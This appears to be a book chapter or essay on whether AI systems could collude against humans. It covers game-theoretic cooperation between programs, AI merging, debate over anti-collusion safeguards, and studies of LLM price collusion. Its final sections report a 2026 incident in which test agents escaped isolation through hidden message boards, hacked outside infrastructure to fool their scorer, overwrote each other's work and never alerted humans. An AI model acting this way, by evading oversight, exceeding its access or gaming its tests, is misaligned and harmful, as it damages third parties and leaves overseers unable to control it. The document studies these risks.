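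Distance does little to separate AI systems. In 1787, news from Georgia took weeks to reach Massachusetts, but two AI systems on different continents can exchange a long document in seconds. Madison observed in "Public Opinion" that better communication in effect makes a country smaller. AI systems are separated instead by barriers that their owners build, such as isolated machines and regular erasure of memory. These barriers could separate systems more completely than distance ever separated citizens, but only if they work and the owners want to keep them. Owners have a reason to remove them, because systems that share information are often more useful.

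The number of systems may also matter less, because copies with the same goal do not have to persuade one another. Coordination still gets harder as the number grows, because agents can duplicate or undo one another's work even when they share a goal.

Copies of a model also have an unusual way to discover their strength. A model that knows a million copies of it are running can guess what they would do from what it would do itself. A debtor in Georgia could not use his own opinions to tell what debtors in Massachusetts wanted. The guess is less reliable for a different model, or for a copy with different instructions. A system that has learned to hide an unwanted goal from its developers also hides it from other systems that might share the goal.

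Distrust is the hardest obstacle to assess. The earlier calculation about informers showed that a large plot is very unlikely to stay secret if each member decides independently whether to betray it. But copies of the same model may all make the same decision, so a plot among them could be exposed with only two members or stay secret with a million, depending on whether the model would report it. Systems from different developers have more reason to distrust each other, because neither knows how the other was trained. Humans can increase distrust by rewarding informers, or by posing as fellow conspirators to see how a system responds.

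### Programs that can read each other

Conspirators who have found one another still need to trust each other's promises. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once without knowing the other's choice.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A and B each get more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating. For AI systems that had defeated humans, cooperating might mean keeping to an agreed division of resources, and defecting might mean trying to seize everything.

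The outcome can change if each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before it moves. Suppose A submits this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If B submits the same rule, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, so B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

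Requiring identical text is fragile, since one extra comma would make both programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, later proposed a more flexible rule. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, the program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. But every level has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so it ends after 20 levels on average. The program at the last level always cooperates, and each level before it copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

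This rule also discourages cheating. A program that always defects meets cooperation only 5 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

These results show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only its own program. The players still have to settle on programs that cooperate with each other.

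#### Why today's AI systems don't fit the theory

The theory assumes that each player can see the exact program that will make the other's move. Most leading companies keep their models' weights secret, so a rival's system cannot inspect them. If a system did obtain them, it would have billions of numbers, and even the developers cannot tell what the model will do by reading those. It would also need to know that the other side was running those weights, and with what instructions, memory and tools.

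Simulation avoids the need to understand the weights, but the simulated system might recognise the test and behave better than it would in reality. Human evaluators already have this problem with language models.

Copies of one model are closer to what the theory requires, and they might cooperate without inspecting anything. Suppose a copy in the prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a probability *p* that its twin will make the same choice. Its expected payoff is 3*p* if it cooperates and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) if it defects, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other copy does. So even near-identical systems might not cooperate, depending on which argument they accept.

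### Merging into one system

Two AI systems could avoid relying on promises by becoming one. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared them to two corporations that want to cooperate. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make managers and employees serve the company's interests instead of their own. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue the goals of both.

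For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell insurance might design a successor that weights both goals equally. They could build it where both can watch, transfer their resources to it a little at a time, and then shut themselves down. Because each transfer is small, neither gains much by cheating at any one step.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs would probably be able to coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale. Dai quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they depend on the country's laws to protect their property. Humans could rely less on such protection if AI systems kept the peace among themselves by merging, because the AIs would then have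 less use for laws that also protected humans.

Dai also saw a danger for systems that let humans correct them. Such a system might be unable to merge with one that refuses human control, because the merged system could not both accept and refuse correction. The correctable system might then lose out to systems that merge freely. But this could also help humans, because a system that insists on remaining under human control is a poor candidate for an alliance against them.

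Merging would enforce a bargain, but the systems would still have to reach one. Each would have reason to seek more weight for its own goal and to exaggerate what it could achieve alone. They would also have to build a successor that reliably pursued the agreed goals, which is the alignment problem that human developers have not solved. No current system can merge with another in this way, so the worry applies to systems much more capable than today's.

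### Can people keep capable systems from colluding?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, believes that people can use very capable AI systems without letting them collude. In 2019, he proposed asking several different systems for competing answers to a question and asking others to criticise those answers. A conspiracy to mislead people would require every critic to stay silent, since any one could expose it. Each system would start every problem without memories of earlier ones and would receive only the information it needed, so it would have no history with its possible accomplices and might not know who they were.

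Drexler's proposal would deliberately create obstacles much like those Madison expected a large country to provide. The AI critics it relies on help most if they fail independently. If ten independent critics each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a deception, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will, but the chance is only 30 per cent if all ten always behave alike.

In an exchange with Drexler in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that it would be arrogant to expect such arrangements to work against 20 systems much more intelligent than people if all 20 would do better by cooperating. He argued that each system could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. Humans could not join this alliance because they would not understand the systems well enough to make the same predictions. Yudkowsky granted that two systems with exactly opposite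 goals might have a reason to betray each other, but thought developers were nowhere near able to give systems such precise goals.

Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem, and not just general claims about intelligent entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and he accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate. But he asked how people could use those systems to protect the world from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler thought the weak systems could help design and build defences quickly enough to leave stronger ones little to exploit.

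Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what a highly capable system would be. Drexler thinks it could be a service that performs a limited task, has no stake in what happens afterwards and so has no reason to conspire. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to have goals of their own that extend beyond the task. They also disagree about whether systems could be able to build strong defences before they were able to collude. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for systems far beyond human ability, while Drexler's depends on people using less dangerous systems well before those exist.

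Commercial pressure also works against Drexler's safeguards, since agents are more useful to customers when they can remember their work and delegate some of it to other agents.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Pricing experiments show that current language models can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two AI agents in charge of prices at rival firms for 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it both firms' past prices. They did not suggest collusion or tell the agents that their competitor was a machine.

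The agents consistently kept prices above the competitive level. When their instructions stressed profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist that owned both. When the instructions also mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Part of the explanation is that the agents avoided price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in the game and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, which made cuts less profitable. The main results held when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent and when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

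Two firms are far fewer than Madison's multitude of interests. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four firms, using inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. If all four firms charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each earned 0.20 a round. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs would earn 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08, about what every firm would earn under full competition. Each firm therefore had a strong incentive to undercut the others.

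The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model. A score of 0 per cent means that firms earned competitive profits, and 100 per cent means that they earned monopoly profits.

| Model used by all four firms | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT firms failed to collude profitably, but customers did not benefit. The firms' prices never settled and drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove buyers away.

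Mixing the models did not reliably help customers either, since mixed markets were on average about as collusive as single-model markets. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one firm for each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT firms were enough to keep any market from settling. As in the earlier model of groups voting on a plan, the effect of adding a member depended on which way that member leaned.

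Lee also found that cooperation could survive free-riding. Among the three models that colluded, Gemini did the most to keep prices high and earned the least, because its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. An alliance of AI systems might similarly last if one member let the others take more than their share.

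Lee reviews other studies with similar results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), two firms that each sold two products divided the market between them without communicating.

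Cooperating on prices is easier than cooperating on a revolt would be. The agents played hundreds of rounds, saw every rival's move and could punish a price cut immediately. A revolt might offer only one attempt, and a system that misjudged the others could be shut down. The agents were also pursuing profit, as instructed, so they had no guilty secret that one of them could reveal. The distrust Madison described as an obstacle doesn't arise when members of a group harm outsiders by doing their jobs.

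### What OpenAI's agents did together

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents showed that they could organise on a much larger scale. The first public account came from their victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not yet know which model was responsible.

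OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing models' hacking abilities with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Agents had begun doing this in training in May. Staff unknowingly erased the first message board when they rebuilt a server in early July, but the agents soon made another.

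The most detailed account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

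#### A common motive

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them, not to overthrow anyone. OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set that none of its models had solved. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every such agent without harming the others, so they had a common interest in finding one, not merely like interests. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

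The agents were also mistaken about their common interest. They believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, and many already had an answer that would have passed. Hundreds of agents can therefore unite around a false belief, much as Madison feared that a passion could spread through a crowd.

#### How they organised

Agents that discovered the board quickly realised they were not alone, and some expressed great excitement. Within three hours of the first message, 53 of them had posted more than a thousand messages. They divided the work, shared discoveries and set rules for managing common resources, such as asking others to hold off or giving them a chance to veto a plan. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved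 things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

The agents showed little of the free-riding that Olson's theory would predict. They often shared information that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice its run.

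Their coordination was far from perfect. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop. One announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it, which none did in time. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

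#### Why nobody informed

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, because it considered this manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined in, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. Only three to six considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

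This is strong evidence against treating the agents as independent informers who were each fairly likely to talk. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none did so would have been only about one in 1,100. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, so nearly all of them could easily have shared a disposition not to report. The result might have been different if the agents had had a simple way to report and training that encouraged them to use it.

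The incident provides less evidence about whether different models would combine. The remaining 5 per cent or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and no other company's systems are known to have taken part. OpenAI also trains some models to work in groups, and it suspects the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training. The agents' apparent loyalty to their peers resembles the behaviour in the peer-preservation experiments, but here it also served a practical purpose.

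It also doesn't show how OpenAI's public products would behave. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also could not rule out that it misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. But they traced messages to the agents that wrote them and checked many examples themselves. OpenAI also reports that the agents shared discoveries and divided the work.

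The agents still depended on machines that humans controlled. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained. But other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not begin shutting down the tests until 19 July, eleven days after the second message board appeared.
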